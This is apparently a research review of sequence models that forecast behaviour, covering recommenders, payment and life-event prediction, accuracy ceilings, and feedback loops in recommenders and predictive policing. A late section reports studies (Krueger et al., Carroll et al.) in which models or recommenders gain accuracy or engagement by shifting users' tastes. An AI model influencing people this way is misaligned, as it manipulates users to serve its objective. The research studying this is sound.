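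In one study, 21 people did nine tasks on Amazon, the blogging site Medium and the design site Dribbble. Some tasks had a precise goal, such as finding a phone, a case and a charger for 1,200 euros. Others were vaguer, such as choosing a friend's birthday present, or open-ended, such as picking three posts to like. The 189 recorded paths were split into 132 for training, 38 for validation and 19 for testing.

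The network identified the type of task correctly in all 19 test paths, but the sample is small. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would get all 19 about one time in seven. Given most of a path, the network predicted the remaining three to five steps with more than 60% accuracy. Everyone did the same nine tasks, though, so its training data probably included similar routes to the same phone by other participants.

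*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (2026) describes everyday browsing as highly regular, because people keep returning to a small set of websites, so it is not necessarily harder to predict. The same regularity can make a person identifiable from a partial, unnamed history. Ou and colleagues designed their model to run on the user's computer partly for this reason.

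### Card payments

*Sequential Recommendation Model for Next Purchase Prediction* (Chen, Reibman and Arora, 2022) uses 2.7 million payments that 46,000 holders of business travel cards made over six months. The model predicts the amount of the next payment and its industry, such as hotels or taxis, which it chooses from about 250 codes.

A separate network compresses each payment into 32 numbers. Its input combines a text embedding of the industry's description with figures on the cardholder's and the merchant's past transactions. A three-layer GRU then reads the last five payments, along with the day of the week, the day of the month and the number of days since the previous payment. It outputs 32 numbers for the next payment, which a decoder turns back into an amount and an industry. Using five past payments worked better than using three, seven or ten.

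The model ranked the correct industry first in 47% of cases and among its top five in 62%. Restaurants make up 31% of the payments and taxis 28%. If each is a single code, always guessing "restaurant" would be right about 31% of the time, and always naming both would cover 59%. The model's first guess is clearly better than the 31% baseline, but its top five guesses are only about three percentage points better than naming the two most common industries.

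Chen and colleagues instead compared the model with two recommenders, GRU4Rec and a self-attention model, AttRec. GRU4Rec's first guess was never right, and AttRec's was right 2.7% of the time. Both scores are far below that of a constant guess, which suggests a fault in the set-up. They had taken both models' settings from a small film-rating dataset and did not retune them for payments. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the added context helped. The average error in predicting amounts was $56.73, but they did not compare this with a simpler method.

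### One vector for several forecasts

A company may want to know whether a customer will leave, what the customer will buy and at what price, without building a model for each question. The RecSys Challenge 2025 asked teams to condense each customer's history into one vector. The organisers then trained small networks on the vectors to forecast what each customer would do over the next 14 days. The data came from an online shop's log of purchases, basket additions and removals, page visits and searches.

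Klenitskiy, Fatkulin and colleagues (2025), in *Encode Me If You Can*, took second place with an approach built around a GRU autoencoder, an encoder-decoder that learns to reproduce its own input. The encoder reads up to 128 events, and its final state becomes the customer's vector. The decoder, trained with teacher forcing, rebuilds the sequence from that vector by predicting several fields for each event, including its type, product category, price band and week. The autoencoder is not trained to predict future behaviour, on the idea that a vector from which a network can rebuild the past will also hold the information required for later forecasts.

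The table gives the team's own validation scores for three forecasts. "Leaving" is a yes-or-no prediction, and the other two are predictions of which of 100 common categories or products the customer will buy.

| Model | Leaving | Category | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU autoencoder, all fields and week | 0.809 | 0.801 | 0.786 | 2.395 |
| GRU autoencoder, only day and event type | 0.813 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 2.363 |
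| Language model reading events as text | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.742 | 2.298 |
| Transformer predicting the next product event | 0.743 | 0.780 | 0.741 | 2.264 |
| Transformer predicting the next page | 0.733 | 0.783 | 0.748 | 2.264 |
| Hand-made features | 0.799 | 0.743 | 0.697 | 2.238 |
| All the team's models combined | 0.821 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 2.426 |

The most surprising result is in the second row. An autoencoder given only the day and type of each event, with no product information, beat both next-event Transformers overall. It also beat the full version on a task the organisers revealed later, forecasting purchases of products that were new to the shop. How often and how recently someone was active seems to matter a great deal for a two-week forecast.

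This comparison doesn't cleanly test reconstruction against next-event prediction, or GRUs against Transformers, because the models had different inputs. The successful autoencoders used all five types of event, while one Transformer used only page visits and the other only product events. An autoencoder limited to product names scored only 2.164. Klenitskiy and colleagues suggest that next-event training may favour recent actions and short-term aims, which would hurt forecasts over 14 days, but they did not train both kinds of model on the same input.

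### Life events, from one step to decades

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households since 1984. They kept 65,606 people with at least ten recorded events and sorted the events into 20 types, such as starting a job, marriage, a medical diagnosis and death. They trained on 80% of the people and tested on the rest.

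LifeSentence is a pretrained language model with 24 billion weights that Liu and colleagues adapted to 18 tasks. Its input describes each event in a line of text that gives the person's age, the year and details such as occupation, and its forecast is also text. The researchers compared it with a GRU, an LSTM and a Transformer, each with three layers of 256 units and trained only on the survey. They also compared it with XGBoost and logistic regression, which used summary features such as counts of past events and the most recent income.

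The table covers three horizons. The percentages show how often a model got the type of event right, and how often it got both the type and the age right to the nearest year. The last column covers the whole remaining record, 23 years on average, and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted list of event types into the real one, so lower is better.

| Model | Next event: type | Next event: type and age | Next three: type | Next three: type and age | Whole record: edits |
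|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% | 46.2% | 20.0% | 8.1 |
| XGBoost | 58.2% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 8.3% | 19.9 |
| GRU | 56.5% | 13.8% | 42.5% | 7.8% | 19.5 |
| LSTM | 56.4% | 11.6% | 41.9% | 5.9% | 26.2 |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% | 39.7% | 5.2% | 32.3 |
| Transformer | 50.4% | 8.8% | 38.4% | 5.4% | 27.2 |

Unlike the encoder comparisons on shopping logs, this one includes an LSTM, which tied with the GRU at predicting the type of the next event. The GRU was better at predicting timing and made far fewer errors over long horizons. The Transformer did worse than logistic regression on event types. All three networks used the same learning rate, and Liu and colleagues report no separate tuning, so the Transformer's result may partly be due to its settings. XGBoost, which receives only the last two event types in order, beat every network trained from scratch at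 predicting one and three steps ahead.

Over the whole record, much of the difference comes from whether a model stops generating at the right point. The networks trained from scratch decode autoregressively, up to a limit of 30 events. The LSTM and the Transformer have 26 or 27 edits per person, so they must often have generated far too many events, and in the published examples the Transformer keeps repeating the same ones. Training also favoured LifeSentence, which learned to generate whole records, while the networks' loss covered one event at a time.

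LifeSentence's lead is modest in predicting the type of event and large in predicting its timing. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to what the language model learned from text before it was trained on the survey. This is plausible, since the model may already have learned roughly how long an apprenticeship lasts. But LifeSentence also received occupations, diagnoses, incomes and satisfaction scores, whereas the GRU, LSTM and Transformer received only event types, ages, sex and year of birth. Without a version of LifeSentence that receives the same limited input, it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the earlier training and how much from the extra data.

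The models' ranking hardly changed when part of the history was missing. With five to ten years blanked out, LifeSentence predicted the next type of event correctly 45.5% of the time, compared with 36.3% for XGBoost, 35.2% for the GRU, 33.8% for the LSTM and 32.4% for the Transformer. In another test, LifeSentence restored the order of shuffled events without any dates. Its Kendall correlation with the true order was 0.912, meaning that about 96% of pairs were in the right order.

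LifeSentence also reproduced the fall in mothers' incomes after childbirth when it estimated incomes from events alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern may come from the survey or from stereotypes in the language model's original training text. They also note that the model gives one forecast per person, with no reliable measure of uncertainty.

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, had far more data. Their model, life2vec, used Danish registers of about six million people, with work and health records dated to the day from 2008 to 2015. Each event enters as a few tokens, such as a job type, an income level or a diagnosis, along with the person's age and the number of days since 1 January 2008. They first trained the model, a Transformer similar to BERT, to restore hidden tokens and recognise the proper order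 of events, then trained it further on one question at a time.

Life2vec predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years of 1 January 2016. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. This was 11% better than the baselines, which included recurrent networks. Making the recurrent networks larger did not help. Life2vec also scored higher than a recurrent network on each of four personality questionnaire items, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Savcisens and colleagues conclude that much of the model's versatility comes from the data.

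A Transformer trained from scratch did best on the Danish registers and worst among the networks on the much smaller German survey. This fits the common view that Transformers need more data than recurrent networks, although the shopping logs gave that view little support. The two studies also differ in much more than size. Life2vec makes a single prediction about each person and never generates future events, and its input includes details that the German Transformer did not receive.

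### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 40% of shoppers with the same five clicks click next on the shoelaces, 35% on shoe B and the rest on other things. The best possible model always predicts the shoelaces and is right 40% of the time. Neither a larger network nor a longer log can raise that figure. *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026) defines predictability as this limit, the highest accuracy any algorithm can reach on a given dataset and task.

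The highest accuracy a model can reach depends on its inputs. Suppose half of those shoppers saw shoe B on sale, and 60% of them click on it while 20% click on the shoelaces. Of the other half, 10% click on shoe B and 60% on the shoelaces. The overall shares are still 35% and 40%, but a model given the sale information can be right 60% of the time.

Savcisens and colleagues note that 160 teams once used a detailed study of children and families to predict life outcomes and did poorly, which suggested a practical limit on accuracy. They argue that daily records of a whole population give a different picture, but the outcome they predicted was early death, which the 160 teams were not predicting.

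Nobody knows the true probabilities behind a log, so researchers estimate the ceiling from entropy, the average number of bits it takes to identify the next action. Eight equally likely actions have an entropy of 3 bits. The usual method comes from research on human movement. As *Limits of Predictability in Top-N Recommendation* (2023) sets out, it estimates the entropy $S$ from the regularities in a person's sequence, using a technique related to file compression. It then solves this equation for the ceiling $\Pi$, where $M$ is the number of different items the person has chosen:

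$$S = -\Pi \log_2 \Pi - (1-\Pi)\log_2(1-\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(M-1)$$

The ceiling given by the equation depends heavily on $M$. For an entropy of 3 bits, it is 35% with 10 items, 78% with 1,000 and 88% with a million. This matters less for movement, where a person has hundreds of possible destinations, than for a recommender with hundreds of millions of items, as *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) points out. Xu and colleagues add that $M$ has no single correct value for a recommender, because it could count the whole catalogue or only the candidates from an earlier stage.

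The equation also gives an upper bound on accuracy, and the best achievable accuracy may be far below it. If eight actions are equally likely, the best model is right 12.5% of the time, whatever the size of the catalogue. Xu and colleagues use this worst case as their estimate, $1/2^S$ for an entropy of $S$ bits, so they do not need $M$. Across real datasets, the estimate had a rank correlation of up to 0.914 with the best accuracy of existing models, which makes it a good guide to which logs are harder to predict. But it is a lower bound on the ceiling, so a model can exceed it, and a model that reaches it may still have room to improve.

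### Choices between two slot machines

Experimenters, unlike shops, can control what a person has seen before a choice. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) pooled 169,376 games by 1,392 people. In each game, the player chooses between two slot machines with different average payouts. The experimenters dictate the first four choices, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. When players have six free choices, trying the less promising machine may increase later winnings, and their first free choices are more varied than when they have only one. Luo and colleagues tested whether this extra variation follows a pattern that simple models miss.

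The traditional model is a logistic regression with three adjustable parameters, one of which represents random noise. Luo and colleagues compared it with seven networks, including an LSTM, a GRU, a Transformer and a GRU with only two units. The table shows how often the models predicted the first free choice correctly, with the networks' results averaged.

| Model | One free choice | Six free choices | Gap in points |
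|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all players together | 80.7% | 73.2% | 7.5 |
| Networks, player unknown | 81.1% | 73.1% | 8.0 |
| Logistic regression, fitted to each player | 79.9% | 73.7% | 6.1 |
| Networks, player known | 81.9% | 75.9% | 6.0 |
| Recurrent networks with earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% | 5.4 |

Without the player's identity as an input, the networks did no better than logistic regression. Adding it raised their accuracy to about two points above the individually fitted regressions in both one-choice and six-choice games, so the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of game stayed the same. That gap was smallest when recurrent networks also received earlier games, but only because their accuracy fell more in the one-choice games.

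The type of network made little difference. Luo and colleagues found that the LSTM and the Transformer each reduced cross-entropy by 38% relative to a constant guess, compared with 37% for the GRU, 31% for the two-unit GRU and 22% for logistic regression.

Luo and colleagues used a GRU encoder-decoder. The encoder reads the four dictated choices and their payouts, and the decoder predicts all six free choices, with teacher forcing only in training. Accuracy rose over the six choices but never reached the level of the one-choice games. The researchers link the rise to exploration, which loses value as fewer choices remain. Accuracy may have stayed lower because the decoder does not appear to receive the payouts that players saw after each free choice, so by the last one it had less information than the players did.

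The paper's evidence does not fully support its title, as Luo and colleagues partly concede. A player's gaze, restlessness or boredom could have influenced the choices without appearing in the data. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people played identical games more than once. Part of the variation in their choices recurred, so it must have had a consistent cause, but a substantial part did not. A model given only the current game cannot predict the part that did not recur, although one that also tracked the player's mood or earlier games might.

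## How predictions change the data that later models learn from, 2016 to 2022

A recommender in use creates a feedback loop through its users. Its predictions determine what they see, they can click only on what they see, and their clicks train the next version. This loop is slower than the one in which a decoder reads its own predictions, which involves no users and ends with the sequence. Scheduled sampling helps with the decoder's loop because the log holds the true next action, but in the loop through users, the predictions have changed the log itself. Some of the clicks it records, though real, would not have happened under a different recommender.

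### Impressions in the early logs

Researchers trained the first recurrent recommenders on logs that other recommenders had already influenced. Hidasi and colleagues acknowledged this for their log of about 13 million video watch events, but they mention no field that marks which views followed a recommendation. Their strongest baseline, based on item co-occurrence, probably resembled some of the platform's own item-to-item recommendations. If those recommendations biased the test at all, they may have biased it towards this baseline, which the recurrent model GRU4Rec beat.

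The XING job data of 2016 recorded what the site had shown its users. It held 202 million impressions from XING's existing recommender, about 23 for each click, bookmark or reply. These impressions predicted users' next actions better than their own earlier actions did. Liu and colleagues scored 380 thousand challenge points by ranking only the adverts each user had already been shown, against 299 thousand by ranking only those the user had acted on. Even putting each user's past impressions in random order scored 324 thousand.

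Liu's team then added the last week's impressions to the training data of their matrix factorisation model, treating each as an action with a hundredth of the usual weight. The model's score rose from 381 to 438, and from 148 to 164 when counting only adverts that a user had not acted on before. They do not report trying this with their LSTM.

The gain has two possible sources. XING's recommender may have predicted people's interests well, so the list of adverts it selected was useful information about them. It may also have kept showing the same adverts the following week, and people were unlikely to click on adverts they weren't shown. In both cases, the challenge rewarded teams for copying the existing recommender, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

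### A loop with two items

Suppose a shop sells grey socks and blue socks, and each pair gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it. The log starts with 11 clicks on the grey pair and 10 on the blue. The shop always shows the pair with more clicks, so the grey pair gets the next 1,000 views and about 100 more clicks.

| | Grey socks | Blue socks |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at the start | 11 | 10 |
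| Impressions at the start | 110 | 100 |
| Clicks after 1,000 more views | 111 | 10 |
| Impressions after 1,000 more views | 1,110 | 100 |
| Share of all clicks | 92% | 8% |
| Clicks per impression | 10% | 10% |

One extra click has led to the grey pair getting 92% of the clicks in the log, although people like the two pairs equally. A next-item model trained on these clicks with cross-entropy would learn to give the grey pair a probability of 0.92. The model would then do well on a held-out test, because all the latest clicks are on the grey pair. Negative sampling would add to the error by treating the blue pair as an item people had passed over, when nobody had been offered it.

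Recording impressions removes the illusion, as the last row shows, but it can't supply information the shop never collected. With 100 impressions, the blue pair's measured click rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the grey pair. If the blue pair's true rate were 13%, the shop could learn this only by showing it more, which might lose clicks in the meantime.

### Simulated users

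Researchers cannot rerun a real shop's history with a different recommender, so they simulated the feedback loop between recommenders and users. Their results depend heavily on how they assumed users behave.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users with fixed tastes in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. Ten new items arrive at each step, and each user picks one item they have not used before. They pick the item with the highest expected value after it is multiplied by a discount factor of $n^{-0.8}$ for place $n$ in the list. The factor at tenth place is 0.16, so a user picks the tenth item over the first only if its expected value is more than six times as high. The simulation therefore assumes that the recommender's order strongly influences choices, although the results held for the other discounts the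 researchers tried.

The simulation compared six recommenders: popularity, matrix factorisation, a method based on item attributes, another based on friends' choices, a random list, and an ideal recommender with access to everyone's true tastes. On one schedule, the recommenders trained once, after 50 steps, and ran for another 50. On the other, they trained after ten steps and again at each of the next 90, on all the data collected so far.

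Chaney's team measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had used by the number either had used. Two users with 50 items each and 10 in common score 10/90, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should use some of the same items, so the researchers compared each score with the score under the ideal recommender.

After a single training, users became slightly more alike than the ideal and then drifted back. With repeated training, every recommender except the random list made users more alike than the ideal, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in value to the users. Those who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to someone else's. Matrix factorisation and the attribute method made users about equally alike, but matrix factorisation concentrated consumption on fewer items.

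Chaney and colleagues also warn that a test on such a log favours recommenders similar to the one that helped produce it. Their example is MovieLens, a site that recommends films by comparing users' ratings and the source of the film ratings in many of the comparisons between encoders.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started from the real ratings in MovieLens-1M. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender, gave every user a list, and added one film from the list to the user's record, with higher-ranked films more likely to be chosen. They tested a popularity list, a nearest-neighbour method and matrix factorisation trained with BPR. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose from round to round, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone shrank. Both changes were steepest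 for matrix factorisation.

The popularity effect follows from a short calculation. If the recommended films are more popular than the average film in the log by an amount $\theta$, and users add $K$ of them to a log $D$, the log's average popularity rises by

$$\frac{K\,\theta}{|D| + K}$$

Each round adds one recommended film for each of the 6,040 users to a log of about a million ratings. This moves the average popularity of films in the log 0.6% of the way toward that of the recommended films. The recommender then trains on the updated log, where films are slightly more popular on average, before the next round.

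The simulation also narrowed the recorded difference between men's and women's tastes in film genres. The recorded tastes of women, who gave about a quarter of the ratings, moved towards the original average of all users, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's records also changed more from where they started. Mansoury and colleagues attribute this to men's larger share of the data. Women's shorter records may also contribute. Women had rated 144 films on average and men 174, so 20 added films would make up 12% of a woman's final record and 10% of a man's.

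In this simulation, a film's place in the list determines whether a user picks it, and the user's taste has no further effect. The researchers point out that the result therefore shows a change in recorded taste, not in what users like. A later model would still learn from the altered record.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, instead let taste itself change. Their single user has an interest $\mu$ in each item and clicks on it with probability $\sigma(\mu)$. After each impression, the interest goes up by a small step $\delta$ if the user clicked and down by $\delta$ if not, so the average change is

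$$\delta\,\bigl(2\sigma(\mu) - 1\bigr)$$

With a step of 0.01 and an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and the interest grows by 0.0046 per impression on average. At an interest of −1, it falls by the same amount. An interest on either side of zero therefore tends to move further from zero. Jiang and colleagues call this degeneration and prove that, under fairly mild conditions of this kind, interest in an item shown repeatedly will pass any limit.

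The simulation had 100 items, and the recommender showed five of them at each of 5,000 steps. Interests became extreme fastest when the recommender picked the items that shifted interest most each time they were shown. The next fastest was a recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests, followed by two that learned from clicks while still trying uncertain items, and then by random recommendations. An accurate recommender keeps showing what the user already likes, so in this model better prediction speeds up the drift. A little random noise sped it up further by leading the recommender to show items that shift interest more, while more noise slowed it. A steady supply of new items also slowed it, because the recommender no longer had to repeat old ones.

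Jiang and colleagues drew the steps from between −0.01 and 0.01 and wrote that every interest would run to an extreme. By the formula above, this is true only for positive steps. With a negative step, a click lowers interest, as when someone tires of a song, and the interest stays near zero. The simulation can't answer the main question, which is whether clicks raise or lower interest in real people. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly, and that they treated items and users as independent.

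None of these three simulations used a recurrent network or a Transformer as the recommender. Later studies with simulated users support the finding about concentration better than the finding that users become alike. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulates an online shop that regularly retrains its recommender. Purchases became more concentrated on a few items under most recommenders, but whether shoppers became more alike depended on the recommender. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) reports a setting in which uniformly random recommendations made users more alike than a recommender with feedback did.

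Individuals can also try more items while total demand narrows, a combination that *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) traces through earlier research. If ten readers who each knew a different author all read the same two new ones, each reads more widely, but sales become more concentrated. Which items become popular may depend partly on luck. In simulations in Burghardt and Lerman's *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), the same item's popularity varied widely between runs.

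### When retraining settles

Services often retrain their models when users' behaviour changes. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues asked whether a repeatedly retrained model eventually stops changing if it helps cause the changes in behaviour. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

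Let $\theta$ be a model's weights and $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. Ordinary training measures the loss $\ell$ on data from a fixed distribution. The performative risk measures it on the data that the model brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Retraining finds the weights that best fit the data produced under the previous model:

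$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same weights, and performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

The paper's biased-coin example shows the difference when adapted to shoppers. Suppose a shop has two equally common kinds of visitor, $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, and the model predicts a purchase with probability $0.5 + \theta x$. The true probability is $0.5 + 0.2x + 0.25\,\theta x$, where the last term is the effect of the prediction, perhaps because the shop shows better offers to likely buyers. Without a model, visitors with $x = 1$ buy 70% of the time.

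| Training round | Weight $\theta$ | Predicted for $x = 1$ | Actual, once the model is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 70% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 0.2625 | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| After many rounds | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% |

Each round closes three quarters of the remaining gap. At the stable point, the forecast matches the outcome exactly, so an ordinary accuracy check would show no error, even though the shop has partly created the 76.7% it predicts.

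The performatively optimal weight is 0.4. With that weight, the model predicts 90% when the true probability is 80%, yet its average squared error is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point. A more extreme forecast makes purchase outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict, which in this case lowers the loss by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it.

Perdomo's team prove that retraining settles on a single stable point if

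$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the distance shrinks when that factor is below 1. This requires people to react weakly to the model compared with how firmly the data determines its weights.

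Retraining a model on data that its own predictions have changed can make its forecasts alternate. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the chance of a jam on a bridge, and drivers all avoid the bridge if the forecast is 50% or more and all take it if the forecast is lower. A forecast of 100% empties the bridge. After retraining on the empty bridge, the app forecasts 0%, so the next day every driver takes the bridge and it jams. Retraining on the jam returns the forecast to 100%, and the cycle repeats forever.

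Perdomo and colleagues also used 18,357 real credit records to simulate a lender whose applicants could alter three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Repeated retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter, and never converged when they were easy to alter. Their proof of convergence covered only the hardest case they tried.

The theorem doesn't cover GRU4Rec or SASRec, because a neural network's loss does not curve upwards everywhere as its weights change. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives a convergence condition that depends on the network's predictions instead of its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data gathered under earlier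 models.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which a stable model is far worse than the best one, and others in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk. The performative prediction framework assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever a service deploys it. That assumption fails for the user in Jiang's model, whose interests carry over from earlier recommendations.

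### Patrols and recorded crime

A police force that uses past crime records to decide where to patrol has a gap in its data similar to the shop's missing impressions, because officers discover crime only where they go. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used, forecasts crime with a Hawkes process, the kind of model that the winning entry in the XING challenge applied to job adverts. Its input is recorded incidents, which differ from the crimes that actually occur.

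Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled predictive policing as an urn of balls, red for crime recorded in area A and black for crime recorded in area B. Each day the force draws a ball at random, sends its one officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is the force's current estimate of A's share of the crime.

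When both areas have the same crime rate, the urn should end up half red, but its share of red instead settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting counts. Starting from 11 red and 10 black balls, the average final share is 52% red, but about a third of the time it ends below 42% or above 63%. Starting from one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely.

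When the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is much worse. If a visit to A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, the officer is certain to end up going only to B, whereas allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 48% of them to A.

Ensign and colleagues repeated the experiment with drug crime in Oakland, using estimates from health surveys as the true rates. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimated drug use differed much less, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would go to the first area 61% of the time, but in a simulation of 1,000 days the urn converged to sending every patrol there. The same happened when they compared the first area with the one ranked second, although the first area's correct share was then 57%.

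Crimes that residents report don't depend on where officers patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. When reported crimes and crimes that officers discover have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols when it is paired with the second-ranked area, close to the correct 57%. When it is paired with the random area, the formula gives it about 66%, where 61% would be correct. The researchers also ran PredPol in a simulation. Its patrol allocations varied widely between runs, and it remained unreliable even with many reported incidents. They propose a correction that discards some of the crimes officers discover in heavily patrolled areas.

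The urn model's assumptions mostly favour the police software. Officers discover crime at its true rate, and residents everywhere report it at its true rate, although the researchers cite evidence that real reporting varies by area and type of crime. But the model leaves out deterrence, which Perdomo's team mention as a likely effect of crime prediction. If patrols prevented crime, officers would find less of it where they went most often, which might slow the runaway feedback.

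### Recommenders that change their users

A click predictor can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a training procedure would lead a model to do the second. Ordinary training adjusts the model to each click as it comes and gives no credit for effects on later users, so it doesn't respond to the incentive to change users, even though the incentive exists.

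Krueger's team built a toy news site in which an article at the top of the page always raises a reader's interest in its topic. Readers who like what they see come back more often, and others less often. A small network predicted which article each reader would click.

In some runs, the researchers added population-based training, which trains 20 copies of the model in parallel and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best every ten steps. This made the predictions more accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed more quickly. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of reader.

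Selection can favor a copy of the model because its audience has become easy to predict, even though its own training did not aim at that. A service that keeps whichever version wins a live test selects in a similar way, though the paper does not study one. The evidence is limited in other ways too. Users' interests also shifted without selection, because the researchers built the shift into the site. At accuracies below 60%, selection produced less shift than ordinary training, so the effect appeared only with fairly strong predictors.

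Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that optimizes for the user's next choice with one that uses reinforcement learning to raise engagement over a longer period. In their simulation, users' tastes shift partly towards what they expect the recommender to offer. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can raise engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

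The table gives total engagement, averaged over 1,000 simulated users. The second column shows engagement calculated from users' tastes when they consumed each item. The other two columns show engagement with the same items, calculated from the tastes users began with and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, respectively.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
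|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Aims at long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with both other columns in its objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the one that optimized only for the next choice. But the items its users consumed had a value of about zero when judged by their initial tastes. Including the other two measures in the objective reduced engagement somewhat and kept users' tastes much closer to their initial ones. The researchers don't claim that initial tastes are the right standard, since people can change their minds for good reasons, but they treat a large shift as a reason to look more closely.

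They also used a sequence model to forecast these shifts before anyone deploys a recommender. They trained a Transformer similar to BERT4Rec on 7,500 simulated histories, each listing the items on offer and the user's choice at ten steps. The model estimates the user's tastes at the next step, and an assumed rule turns those into a probability for each item on offer. To test a new recommender, the program draws a choice from these probabilities, adds it to the history and repeats, so the model's later predictions depend on its earlier ones.

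The Transformer ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the one that shifted tastes most. It estimated a total of 8.91 for the long-term recommender without the added terms, while the three scores in the table add up to 6.33. The Transformer may have underestimated this recommender's effects on users because they were missing from its training data.

Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would gain by shifting users' tastes, and they note that not every real service offers that opportunity. Real tastes also depend on beliefs about much more than what a feed will show next. In 2022 Carroll's group wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence recommenders have in practice.

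## Measuring and correcting the loop in working systems, 2016 to 2026

Measuring a feedback loop outside a simulation is difficult because logs don't show what people would have done with a different recommender. Researchers have tried to infer the recommender's effect from ratings, labelled or randomised what people see, and run live experiments.

### How much of a log the recommender produced

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to separate a recommender's influence from people's own tastes using only a finished table of ratings. They assumed that the recommender keeps suggesting items similar to those a person has rated, and that people accept with a fixed probability $\alpha$. After some rescaling, the observed table is the true one plus a series of fading echoes:

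$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}}\left(I + \alpha S + \alpha^2 S^2 + \dots\right), \qquad S = R_{\text{true}}^{\top} R_{\text{true}}$$

$S$ contains the similarities between items. The series converges only if the feedback effects fade, so the method assumes that the recommender doesn't dominate the log.

A standard matrix decomposition splits the table into shared patterns, such as a group of people who all like westerns, and gives each pattern a strength $\sigma$. One formula per pattern then removes the echoes:

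$$\sigma_{\text{true}} = -\frac{1}{2\alpha\sigma_{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2\sigma_{\text{obs}}^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an observed strength of 1 shrinks to 0.62, while a strength of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.099. The method therefore attributes much of any strong shared pattern to the recommender. Sinha and colleagues counted a rating as influenced if it deviated from the usual relation between observed and corrected ratings for its item.

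| Dataset | Known source of feedback | Ratings counted as influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two versions) | None | 4% and 5% |
| Music Lab, download counts hidden | None | 11% |
| Music Lab, download counts visible | Other listeners' downloads | 15% |
| Netflix | Recommender | 27% |
| MovieLens, 100,000 to 10 million ratings | Recommender | 28% to 38% |

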